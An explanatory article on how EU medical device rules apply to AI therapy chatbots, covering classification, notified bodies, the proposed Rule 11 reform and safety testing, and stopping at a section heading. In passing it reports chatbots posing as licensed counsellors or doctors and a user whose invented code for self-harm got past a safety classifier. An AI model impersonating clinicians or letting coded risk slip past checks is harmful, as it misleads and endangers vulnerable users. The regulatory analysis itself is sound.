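# Can EU medical device certification verify what AI therapy apps claim?

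## How the EU checks medical software, and what therapy apps claim

A therapy chatbot is a program that converses with people about their mental health, usually through a phone app. Some developers offer their chatbot as general support, while others say it relieves depression or anxiety, a claim that can make it a medical device in the European Union. Medical devices there are governed by *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, which has applied since May 2021. Before a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must show that it meets the MDR, a procedure called conformity assessment. For devices above the lowest risk class, a certifier called a notified body must take part.

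Few generative chatbots have been approved as medical devices. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which had approval under the MDR or from the American or Australian regulator as of September 2024. Of these, 59% were presented as medical experts, often with a title such as "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks, Travers and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot on Character.AI that presented itself as a licensed counsellor in practice since 1999, above a small notice telling users to treat everything it wrote as fiction. According to the same paper, regulators never evaluate the large majority of digital products that make medical claims. Its six authors all work for Unmind, which sells its own mental health chatbot.

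### How a therapy chatbot is built

Developers of older mental health chatbots wrote the replies in advance and programmed the rules for choosing among them, so a reviewer could in principle read every reply the chatbot could give. Generative chatbots instead compose a new reply to each message. Parks and colleagues describe this change as trading predictability for flexibility.

A generative chatbot is built on a base model, a general-purpose language model that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Another company often supplies this model. The developer steers it with a system prompt, written instructions that accompany every conversation and that the user normally never sees. In a therapy app, these instructions might specify a style of therapy, a tone and some forbidden topics. Many developers also add safety filters, separate programs that scan the conversation for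 signs of danger. The app is the user interface, with the chat window, reminders and perhaps a button that calls a crisis line.

Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, shows how one of these parts can respond to risks that another misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational model that responds to signs of risk as it talks with the user, and an independent classifier that checks for suicide and self-harm. In a sample of 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The conversational model had supplied crisis information in 77 of them. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency, and later messages that contained only the code did not trigger the classifier.

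Sword Health, another developer, designed a safety layer that works with different base models and needs no retraining of any of them. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe its three steps:

1. A small classifier reads each new message together with the earlier conversation and flags possible harm to the user or to others.
2. A second model reasons about the flagged message, to separate real danger from exaggeration, metaphor or talk of past events.
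3. If the danger looks real, the system adds a crisis protocol to the instructions for the next reply.

The company's researchers tested the layer with two base models in conversations with simulated patients, and psychologists who did not know there were two conditions rated the replies. Without the layer, the estimated probability of a proper response to a crisis was 63% for GPT-5-chat and 28% for Qwen3.5-27B. With it, the probability was about 88% for both. The developer produced these figures using simulated patients, but the gap between the two base models matters for any certifier. A good result for one combination of parts is little evidence about another, and a developer can replace a part without changing the app's name.

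### Why the same message can get different replies

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software then draws one at random, favouring the likelier tokens. A setting called temperature controls the draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. The software then picks the less likely token in about 30% of runs. At a temperature of 0.5, it in effect squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which lowers that share to about 16%. At zero, it should always pick the likelier token. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early difference can make two replies diverge.

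Even at a temperature of zero, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites repeated runs at temperature zero in which a model's accuracy on the same test varied by more than ten percentage points. Specially written software can remove this source of variation, so it is partly an engineering choice.

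*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several types of processor. It was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers were affected less than long ones because they contain fewer tokens. Therapy chatbots are probably among the more affected uses, because a reply to someone in distress can reasonably begin in many ways and may run to several sentences.

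Over longer periods, the replies of every app built on a base model can also shift, because the company that hosts the model may replace it with a new version under the same name without announcing it.

The MDR requires software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance", and Ebers (2024) argues in *AI Robotics in Healthcare* that systems with unpredictable output may struggle to meet this requirement. Unpredictable output also limits what a small test can show. If a chatbot mishandles a certain message in one run out of fifty, a tester who sends that message ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

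### Who does what under the MDR

No public authority approves a medical device before it goes on sale in the EU. The work falls to four parties.

The manufacturer is whoever markets the device under its own name. For a therapy chatbot, that is the app's developer, even if another company trained the base model. The manufacturer must manage risks, evaluate the clinical evidence, compile the technical documentation and run a quality management system that includes control over suppliers. It then draws up a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the product, and adds the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the device meets EU law. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking.

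A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that assesses devices and issues certificates. According to the European Commission, a member state designates a notified body after national authorities and experts from other European countries have checked its organisation, resources and procedures. A manufacturer may apply to any notified body designated for its type of device, but only one at a time, and must disclose any earlier refusal. The manufacturer pays for the assessment, and notified bodies must publish their standard fees.

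Competent authorities are the national regulators that police devices on the market. When one has reason to believe a device is dangerous or breaks the rules, it must evaluate the device. It can demand the manufacturer's documents and access to the product, and it can order corrections. If the manufacturer does not act, the authority can take the device off its national market.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) brings these regulators together. Each member state appoints experts to it, and a Commission representative chairs the meetings without a vote. The group helps write the guidance on how manufacturers and notified bodies should apply the MDR. That guidance contains much of the practical detail for software.

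How much outside checking a device gets depends on its risk class. The European Commission (2012) gave the physical examples below under the directive that preceded the MDR. The software examples come from Marsfeldt and colleagues.

| Class | Risk | Physical example | Software example | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Sticking plaster | Fertility calculator | The manufacturer alone |
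| IIa | Medium-low | Dental filling material | Program that lists cancer treatments suited to a patient's history | Manufacturer and notified body |
| IIb | Medium-high | X-ray machine | App that detects an abnormal heartbeat and contacts clinicians | Manufacturer and notified body |
| III | High | Heart valve | Image analysis that guides treatment of acute stroke | Manufacturer and notified body |

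A few class I devices, such as those with a measuring function, need a notified body for that one aspect. Manufacturers must hold clinical evidence for devices in every class, including class I, where no outsider reviews it before sale. A therapy app's class depends on its intended purpose and on Rule 11, the MDR's rule for software. The Commission proposed a reform of the MDR in December 2025, which was still under debate in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*.

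Some of the closest evidence on therapy apps comes from Great Britain, which has a similar system, with "approved bodies" in place of notified bodies and a UKCA mark as the counterpart to the CE marking. *Digital mental health technology* (2025), from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, makes the same distinction for mental health apps, with self-certification for class I and outside assessment for higher classes.

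### A fictional chatbot and its three claims

Consider a fictional chatbot for adults with mild to moderate depression. Its developer sells it as a phone app, built on another company's base model, and no clinician reads the conversations. The developer makes three claims:

- It reduces symptoms of depression in eight weeks.
- It recognises a suicidal crisis and directs the user to help.
- It is always improving.

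Article 7 of the MDR prohibits developers from misleading users about a device's purpose, safety or performance in advertising or instructions. But the three claims need very different evidence.

Testing the claim about symptoms requires a comparison group, because many people with mild depression feel better after eight weeks whatever they do. A fall in users' scores alone does not show that the app helped.

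The crisis claim concerns rare events. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, and only six contained confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model offered crisis information in all six, which is reassuring, but six cases are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate. The claim also covers both recognising a crisis and responding to it, and a chatbot may recognise a crisis but still respond badly.

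Taken literally, "always improving" means the product will keep changing, so next month's user may not get the version that somebody checked. The claim also doesn't specify what will improve, and an update could make conversations warmer while making the app worse at handling crises.

### What a check can establish

When a product carries a certificate, people can easily confuse whether its paperwork meets a rule, whether a stated claim is true, and whether the product is safe to use.

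For the fictional chatbot, the paperwork question is whether the developer's file contains what the MDR requires, such as a clinical evaluation and an analysis of the risk that the app overlooks a crisis. Whether the claim about symptoms is true depends on what happens to users' depression, not on how well the developer has documented the claim. Safety in use also includes harms that no claim mentions. For example, someone with psychosis might download an app meant for people with depression, or a user might put off seeing a doctor because the chatbot is always available.

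The answers can differ for the same app. It may be harmless but do nothing for depression, or relieve depression but fail the one user in a hundred who is in danger. Its file may also be complete even though the trial supporting it is weak.

The MDR requires the paperwork to include enough evidence, of high enough quality, for a competent assessor to judge whether the device is safe and delivers its intended benefit. A notified body that applies this strictly checks more than whether the paperwork is complete. But it is unclear how much anyone can learn about a chatbot from a file its developer compiled, because the chatbot's replies vary from run to run and its parts can change.

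An independent audit here means a check against a stated standard by a party that neither built nor sells the product and has enough access to find a failure. The study of Ash had access to thousands of real conversations, but four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI. An academic who types test messages into a public app is independent of the developer but cannot see the system prompt, the safety filter's records or, in many cases, which version of the model is answering.

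On paper, a notified body meets the whole definition. Annex VII of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires it to be independent of the manufacturer and of any other business with an interest in the device. The MDR also provides the standard for the assessment, and Article 53 entitles the notified body to any information it needs from the manufacturer. The same article requires notified bodies to stay free of financial pressure, which is a real concern because the manufacturer chooses and pays its assessor.

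## When a therapy app must go to a notified body

A therapy app must go to a notified body only if it is a medical device and falls in a class above the lowest. The developer first decides whether the app meets both conditions, often before any regulator knows about it. These decisions depend heavily on how the developer describes the app's purpose.

### What makes an app a medical device

Under the MDR, a medical device is a product, including software, that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as the "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". Depression counts as a disease, so an app intended to relieve it is a device. The same test applies whether a chatbot uses scripted replies or a language model.

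Which law applies to a product depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. Two identical objects can therefore fall under different laws. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a flat wooden stick, which is a food accessory when a company sells it for ice lollies and a medical device when a company sells it for examining a patient's mouth.

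The EU Court of Justice confirmed the manufacturer's central role in 2012, in *Brain Products* (case C-219/11). BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, without a CE marking for medical devices. A German competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sales. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The directive then in force listed investigating a physiological process among the purposes of a device, without adding that the investigation had to be medical. The Court still ruled that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, sports equipment that measures bodily functions would need certification too.

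*Snitem* (case C-329/16), decided in 2017, concerned software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. A French trade association and Philips France challenged a national rule that required a separate French certification for such programs. The EU Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it doesn't act in or on the body. The Court also held that use in a medical setting does not by itself make software a device, and that some modules of a program can be devices while others are not. The developer of a therapy app can therefore have the chatbot certified without including the appointment calendar.

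Both judgments interpreted the old directive, but the MDR's definition of a medical device still centres on the manufacturer's intention. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026) point out in *Emerging shadow health systems* that, with suitable descriptions and disclaimers, a manufacturer can therefore argue that its product has no medical function and avoid the MDR altogether. Tools that do similar things can then face very different obligations.

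### Where wellness ends

The MDR's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being from the regulation. This boundary is hard to draw for mental health, because people without an illness also have low mood, worry and poor sleep. The most detailed worked examples come from the MHRA, whose guidance on digital mental health products covers both British and EU rules.

In one of its examples, a product that supports the treatment of poor sleep has no medical purpose if it is only for well-being and the problem is too mild to be part of a diagnosable condition. It gains a medical purpose if the developer extends the description to poor sleep that may be part of insomnia disorder or major depression. Adding that better sleep can prevent depression also gives it a medical purpose, because prevention of disease is on the list. A product for reducing stress in people with epilepsy has a medical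 purpose even if their stress is mild, because it targets people with a diagnosed condition.

The developer doesn't have to use a diagnostic term. "Low mood" is enough if the description could include people whose symptoms are severe enough for a diagnosis. The agency also looks for indirect signs, such as use of the PHQ-9, a nine-question questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27. If an app includes it and lets people continue whatever their score, the app appears to be for people with depression as well. Another sign is a recommendation from the National Health Service.

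A wellness description therefore helps a developer only if the product's other marketing and its actual use are consistent with it. The guidance describes a company whose website promises better well-being, but whose social media posts suggest that its app lowers the risk of depression, or a case where doctors regularly recommend the app to patients with moderate depression. The company can either treat the product as a medical device or remove the suggestions and make sure that nobody uses or recommends the product for a medical purpose. The second option may be difficult for a popular chatbot.

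The second test in the British guidance is whether the software does enough to count as a device. A digital book of exercises from which the user picks a chapter does not, even if it is about depression. A program that personalises its output or processes information with AI does. The agency lists an "AI coach / companion / therapist" that replies to the user's messages as an example of high functionality, so a generative chatbot will almost always pass this test, and its status depends on the first.

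#### How much a disclaimer can do

An app's marketing can diverge widely from its disclaimers. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, a blood pressure app from a Hong Kong company. The app had an estimated five million downloads by June 2024 and offered a GPT-4-based chatbot called "AI Doctor", which was presented as several different medical specialists. When first opened, the app displayed a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice, but the chatbot then suggested diagnoses and treatment plans.

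Freyer and colleagues tested the chatbot in three scenarios, and two physicians judged its replies. In one, the user had shortness of breath and chest pain after a long flight, possible signs of a blood clot in the lung, and the chatbot suggested jet lag. In another, the user's sister had died of cancer, and the user carried the same gene and was unsure whether they could go on. The chatbot recommended talking to a professional about genetic testing, but the physicians found that it had failed to address the user's mental state. Three conversations are too few to measure how often the app fails, but the legal conclusion did not depend on a failure rate. The researchers concluded that the app qualified as a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose, regardless of its disclaimer.

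Delegates from industry, clinical practice, regulation and universities took a similar view at a British workshop in February 2026, part of the MHRA's programme for trying out rules on medical AI. They noted that verbs such as "alleviate", "assess", "diagnose", "reduce" and "screen" tend to imply a medical purpose, as do the words "disorder" and "syndrome", though no single word determines whether a product has one. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the discussion but does not state the agency's policy.

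The delegates also considered how the chatbot words its replies. They thought "You may have this disease" left the decision with the user, while "You have this disease" amounted to medical advice and would probably make the product a device, even with a disclaimer. This distinction is hard to apply to a generative chatbot, which may produce either sentence in reply to the same message.

ChatGPT Health raises the same question on a much larger scale. OpenAI launched it in the United States in January 2026 as a separate health area of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and health apps. According to van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, it uses the same underlying model as ordinary ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not present it as a medical device. In June 2026 it was still unavailable in the EU, the UK and Switzerland. The two lawyers infer that providers expect trouble with European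 regulators over such products. Ordinary ChatGPT is available in Europe, and OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people worldwide ask it health questions each week.

### How design choices change the answer

A developer's description has to fit what the chatbot does. Marsfeldt and colleagues studied this for a chatbot that supports people after a stroke. Two human-computer interaction researchers wrote ten design questions and assessed the possible answers against EU law. Four legal scholars then reviewed the analysis independently, and the group repeated this three times until everyone agreed. The result is a careful legal opinion, and a regulator might disagree with parts of it.

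The same advice can count as wellness advice or therapy depending on its intended users. Advice to take a daily walk is wellness advice when a chatbot gives it to the general public. It may count as therapy when the developer offers the chatbot to stroke survivors and presents walking as a way to recover movement. By the same reasoning, a breathing exercise may be wellness advice when offered "for a calmer evening" but therapy when offered "for your panic disorder".

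A chatbot's role also affects whether it counts as a medical device. The study distinguishes four roles, from least to most likely to qualify: an assistant that displays existing information, an educator that explains it, a coach that encourages general healthy behaviour, and a clinical expert that applies medical knowledge to the user's own case. If a chatbot plays several roles, the one with the greatest medical consequences normally determines its status. An occasional reply that conflicts with the chatbot's stated purpose does not change that status, but repeated ones may lead a regulator to reassess it.

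Replies that tell the user what to do are stronger evidence of a medical purpose than replies that only inform. Telling people that a drooping face and a weak arm can be signs of stroke is general education. A chatbot designed to assess a user's reported symptoms and send the user to emergency care is sorting patients by urgency, which suggests a medical purpose. Merely encouraging people to see a clinician is not enough to suggest one. By the same reasoning, a therapy app that decides which users are in crisis is more likely to have a medical purpose than one that only shows a permanent link to a crisis line.

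An app is unlikely to count as a medical device just because it gives unprompted advice, such as a tip of the day that every user receives. It probably will count as one if it bases the advice on a known health condition or on a prediction of what the user will need. A message such as "You have sounded low since Thursday, so let's try a thought exercise" would be closer to this second kind of advice, because the chatbot has drawn a conclusion about the user's mood and chosen a response.

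The study is less convincing on product names. It treats branding as mostly secondary, so a product marketed as an "AI doctor" might still be an educator if it gives only general information. But promotional material is part of the intended purpose, and MHRA guidance lists "AI therapist" among the terms that probably indicate treatment. A name is therefore evidence against a developer who denies any medical purpose. The names of the many unapproved chatbots that pose as doctors or therapists don't prove that all of them are devices, but they suggest that many developers have not addressed whether their products are devices.

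A chatbot's technology doesn't affect whether it is a device, but it does affect how hard it is for the developer to prove the device safe. A chatbot that retrieves passages from an approved library falls between those with scripted replies and those that generate replies freely, and it lets an assessor trace each answer to its source. Prof. Valmed, which works this way, was the first chatbot for diagnostic and therapeutic decisions to receive a class IIb certificate. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative model that had one.

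### Rule 11 and the fictional chatbot

Once an app is a device, Rule 11 usually decides its class. The rule's first part puts software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" in class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause "a serious deterioration of a person's state of health or a surgical intervention", and to class III if they could cause "death or an irreversible deterioration". A second part covers software that monitors physiological processes. All other software is in class I.

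A therapy chatbot may provide no information for anyone's decision, because the conversation itself is the treatment. Read literally, the rule would then oddly treat it as "other software" and put it in class I, where no notified body reviews it.

Official guidance closes most of this gap. MDCG 2019-11, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, treats the phrase about information for decisions as a general description of how medical software works. The MHRA follows this interpretation and concludes that almost every mental health product that is a device will be in class IIa or higher under the MDR. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revised edition in June 2025. A blogger's summary, *EC revised guidance on qualification* (2025), lists new examples of software intended to treat, a clarification of this part of Rule 11 and an additional example of a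 class I product. The guidance does not bind the courts, so a developer could still argue for the literal reading, but a notified body or regulator would probably reject that argument.

To separate the higher classes, the guidance borrows a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. It combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the part that the software plays in care:

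| What the software does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives decisions about care | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs decisions about care | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Even the mildest combination gives class IIa, which explains why developers complain about the rule.

Other rules can override this result, because the strictest rule that fits a device applies. Rule 22 puts a therapeutic device in class III if it has a "diagnostic function which significantly determines the patient management by the device". A typical example is a defibrillator that analyses the heart's rhythm and decides whether to give a shock. The 2019 edition of the software guidance also gave the example of a cognitive therapy program that adapts its treatment of depression according to its own diagnostic feedback.

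The fictional chatbot from the previous section could thus fall into almost any category, depending on the words its developer chooses:

| Stated purpose | Medical device? | Probable class today | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support with everyday stress, for people without a mental health condition | No, if advertising and use agree | None | It targets no disease |
| The same, with adverts promising a lower risk of depression | Yes | IIa | Prevention of disease is a medical purpose |
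| Reduces symptoms in adults with mild to moderate depression | Yes | IIa or IIb | It treats a disease, and assessors may differ on how serious the condition is |
| Recognises a suicidal crisis and directs the user to help | Yes | IIb or III | A wrong decision could end in death |
| Measures the severity of depression and chooses the therapy | Yes | III | Its own diagnosis determines the treatment |

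The row about crises gives developers a reason not to promise that their app will recognise suicidal users. That promise may put the app in a higher class than a promise only to relieve symptoms. Yet users of either app may become suicidal. Leaving out the promise can reduce outside checking, but it does not remove that risk, which the developer must still address in the technical documentation.

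The last row is uncertain for a different reason. Generative chatbots adapt to the user in every reply. Whether this is a diagnostic function depends on whether the software assesses the illness or only responds to what the user has just written. Developers have good reason to describe it as only responding.

The class also matters under the EU's AI Act. As Marsfeldt and colleagues note, AI systems that are medical devices in class IIa or higher automatically count as high-risk, which brings further duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A chatbot that stays outside the MDR as a wellness product normally avoids these duties and only has to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

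### Should the stated purpose decide?

Ostermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that language models with therapy-like functions should be regulated as medical devices. They cite documented harms, including suicides, and note that such systems often imitate therapists without oversight. On this view, a chatbot that guides a depressed person through therapeutic exercises needs the same safeguards whether or not its maker uses the word "therapy".

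Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, reach a similar conclusion about chatbots that people treat as friends. They want the law to consider a product's actual effects and uses as well as its declared purpose. The current approach assumes that a manufacturer can identify a product's function in advance and print it on a label. But a companion chatbot's function may develop over months of conversation, as the chatbot remembers what the user has told it and responds to their feelings. When a human friend who is a therapist starts giving professional advice, both people usually notice the change, but a chatbot can shift from friend to therapist with nothing to mark it.

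The main difficulty with a functional test is that if a product's function emerges only through use, its developer cannot know before selling it whether it needs a certificate, and a notified body cannot know what to examine. A stated purpose gives both of them a specific group of patients, condition and expected benefit to check. It is hard to say what evidence would be enough for a general chatbot that millions of people use for homework, recipes and comfort after a breakup. Regulators would also need data from private conversations to find out what the chatbot was doing.

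Relying on the stated purpose rewards developers for claiming less. A developer who claims to treat depression has to produce clinical evidence and pay for an assessment, while a competitor with the same base model and a vaguer website does not. Delegates at the Airlock workshop said that if a regulated app restricts what its chatbot will discuss, users may take their questions to a general chatbot with fewer restrictions. The delegates wanted unregulated language models to stop giving medical advice, which would remove the regulated apps' disadvantage but also deprive many people of a source of information they value.

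In January 2026, Slingshot AI withdrew its mental health chatbot Ash, described in the previous section, from the UK. The withdrawal does not establish that Ash was a medical device, since a company can leave a market for several reasons. But UK rules are awkward for any product like it.

Great Britain still uses classification rules derived from the old EU directives. Under these rules, software for direct diagnosis is in class IIa, and active devices that no specific rule covers are in class I. A chatbot that treats depression without diagnosing it therefore seems to fall in class I, so its developer could self-certify it. Northern Ireland applies the MDR, under which the same chatbot would be at least class IIa. The MHRA notes that many app stores treat the UK as a single market, so a device sold through them must meet both sets of rules, including the stricter MDR.

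People in Britain who lost access to Ash could still talk to ChatGPT about their depression. Whether this made them less safe depends on how well the two products handle such conversations, which the rules on intended purpose do not cover. Supporters of a functional test see the case as evidence that general chatbots need more checking, but a developer could equally cite it as a reason to require less of specialised ones.

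Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik suggest that the Commission presume software has a medical purpose if it processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised health guidance. This would keep the existing test, but the manufacturer would have to prove that its software has no medical purpose. The presumption would probably cover a product like ChatGPT Health, which can read medical records, but it might not cover a therapy chatbot that receives only what the user types. As an alternative, they suggest adding such systems to Annex XVI of the MDR, which already applies the regulation to certain products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses.

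The British guidance goes some way towards a functional test without changing the law. To establish a product's intended purpose, it suggests checking what typical users understand and monitoring how people use the product. A developer that knows its users are depressed, and benefits from that, would struggle to argue that it intended something else. It is uncertain how far an EU court would accept such evidence after *Brain Products*, which made the manufacturer's intention decisive.

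### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

In December 2025, while academics were arguing for more regulation of therapy chatbots, the European Commission proposed less regulation for much medical software in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), also known as COM(2025) 1023. An evaluation of the existing rules had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the evaluation also found "unnecessary up-classification" of software, especially where a program contributes only indirectly to clinical decisions. The proposal also covers audits, certificates and planned changes to devices.

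The EU's proposed revision of Rule 11 would lower the class of some software. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), manufacturers whose devices drop to a lower class would benefit mainly because they would no longer need a notified body. The firm names patient self-management apps as one group that the current rule has affected.

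Commentators disagree about how many products would drop to class I. deGRANDSON, a company that sells compliance training, predicts in *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1* that the vast majority of medical software would. Others expect much of it to remain in class IIa. An objection from COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, helps explain the disagreement. COCIR supports simpler rules but argues in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that the expressions "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" in the new text are too open to interpretation. It has proposed alternative wording.

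All three would matter for the fictional chatbot. Its developer could argue that the app only informs adults with a fairly mild condition, who then decide what to do. That would make it similar to an interactive self-help book, and class I would seem appropriate. But no clinician reads the conversations, and the user follows the exercises because the chatbot suggests them. An assessor could reasonably conclude that the app drives the user's care or provides that care itself.

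"Risk of causing" is even harder to interpret. If the chatbot encourages a suicidal user, it contributes to the harm. If it overlooks the signs and carries on with a breathing exercise, the developer may argue that the illness caused the harm and the software only failed to prevent it. Overlooking a crisis is one of a therapy app's most important risks, so a definition of "causing" that excluded omissions would put the app in a lower class than its dangers justify. The international regulators' grid supports a higher class, because it treats a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support.

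Class I would be difficult to defend under either interpretation for an app that claims to recognise a crisis, because people can die in a crisis. Only the claim to relieve mild or moderate depression could plausibly be classified differently under the new wording. If a developer makes only that claim, the wording could determine whether anyone outside the company reads the clinical evidence before the app goes on sale.

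The proposal would also change who settles such arguments. Under the present rule, a therapy app's developer usually has to go to a notified body, which can dispute the class. A developer who concludes that its app is in class I doesn't need a notified body's agreement. A competent authority can normally challenge that decision only after the app is on the market and someone has noticed it. Vague wording is therefore riskier at the boundary between classes I and IIa than at the higher boundaries.

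In a June 2026 progress report, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, said that governments welcomed the proposal's aims but needed more work before they could agree on a position. In the Parliament, the public health committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

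Health ministers adopted the Council's position on 8 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomed parts of it but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI. The association suggested that regulators instead reduce checks and costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. It represents German testing companies, some of which are notified bodies and would lose work if software moved to class I. Its criticism suggests that the ministers kept the general direction of the Commission's reform, though it covers medical devices as a whole and includes little about therapy apps.

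Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text. The existing Rule 11 remains in force until a new regulation applies, so a developer who wants to sell a chatbot in the EU as a treatment for depression should expect to need a notified body.

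## What a notified body examines before it certifies an app

The developer of a class IIa or IIb app can choose between procedures, but most manufacturers use the one in Annex IX of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation. By February 2026, notified bodies had received about 19,000 applications for the quality management part of this procedure and 2,300 for its main alternative. These figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed every notified body for the European Commission.

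Under Annex IX, a notified body examines how the company works and reads a file about the product. The fictional depression chatbot would go through these steps:

| Step | What the developer supplies | Who examines it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Description of the app and company, quality procedures, clinical evaluation plan, draft declaration of conformity | Application reviewers | Contract or refusal |
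| Audit | Access to premises, staff and records | Audit team | Audit report, with faults to correct |
| Review of the file | Technical documentation | Product reviewers | Questions, then an assessment |
| Clinical review | Clinical evaluation and its data | Reviewers with clinical expertise, and outside experts if necessary | Clinical evaluation assessment report |
| Decision | Nothing new | Staff who took no part in the assessment | Certificate, with or without conditions, or refusal |

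### Application and contract

The notified body first checks whether the developer's application is complete, whether the product is a medical device and whether the developer has classified it correctly. It also checks that its designation covers the product. Designations use a list of codes for types of device, which includes software but not language models. A notified body can therefore have the right code without having any experience with chatbots.

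Assessors examine only the product described in the certification application. If the developer treats an app's companionship mode as a separate module without a medical purpose, users might spend most of their time in a mode that no assessor has examined.

### The audit of the company

Auditors visit the company to check whether its quality management system works in practice. They read the procedures for designing, testing and changing the app and compare them with what the staff did. For example, they might pick one past change to the system prompt and ask for the risk analysis, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. If the company follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU accepts as a way of meeting the law, the auditors must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can justify their doubts.

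At least one member of the notified body's team should have assessed similar technology before. Where such experience is "not immediately obvious or applicable", the notified body can instead document why it chose the team. Generative therapy chatbots could easily fall under this exception, because hardly any have been through the procedure.

An audit reveals much more about how a company follows its procedures than about how its chatbot talks to users. For example, a developer might require every update to pass a test of fifty messages and keep perfect records of the results. The auditors could find those records in order even if the test was far too easy.

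The base model is even harder to examine this way. Auditors can visit a supplier's premises "if appropriate", but the company that trained the model normally has no duties of its own under the MDR, so auditors mostly see the app developer's precautions against the model's faults.

### What the file contains

Annex II of the MDR prescribes the contents of the technical documentation. For a therapy chatbot, its six parts would include:

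- a description of the app, with its intended purpose, intended users, contraindications, risk class and any new features
- the label and instructions for use
- the design process and the suppliers involved in it, such as the company behind the base model
- a list of the MDR's safety and performance requirements, with the method by which the app meets each one
- the analysis of benefits and risks
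- test results and the clinical evaluation.

A developer's file can be complete without advertisements, app-store pages or social media posts, even though these help define the app's intended purpose. A notified body can ask for them, but if it doesn't, the assessor may not see claims that the developer makes only there.

The claim that the fictional chatbot reduces symptoms in eight weeks would probably appear in the clinical evaluation as a benefit, and the assessor would have to compare it with the data. The crisis claim might appear only in the risk analysis, as a safety measure, especially if the developer wanted to avoid a higher risk class. "Always improving" would probably be left out of the file, since it doesn't describe the version under assessment.

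The file must give full test protocols and methods of analysis, but for software, Annex II typically requires only summary results. An assessor might read that the chatbot passed 480 of 500 test conversations. The assessor would have to request the transcripts to find out what happened in the 20 that failed, or whether the other 480 should have passed.

### When nobody reads the file

For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body can issue a certificate after reading only a sample of the products' files. Article 52 of the MDR requires it to assess at least one representative device for each category in class IIa and for each "generic device group" (a set of devices with similar purposes or common technology) in class IIb. It examines further samples in the years after certification.

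Sampling makes no difference to a company with only one app, because the notified body will review that app's technical documentation. But if a company makes four class IIa chatbots on the same base model, for depression, panic attacks, insomnia and social anxiety, the notified body might place them in one category and at first review only the documentation for the depression chatbot. All four could then go on sale with the notified body's identification number next to the CE marking.

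When choosing which technical files to sample, the notified body must consider how new the technology is, how similar the designs and purposes are, and what earlier assessments found, and it must record its reasons. This works reasonably well for products such as catheters in several lengths. Similarity is harder to judge for chatbots, since two apps can share a base model and differ only in a page of instructions, yet respond very differently to someone in danger. A careful notified body could read every file, but the MDR does not clearly require it to.

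### Who tests the chatbot

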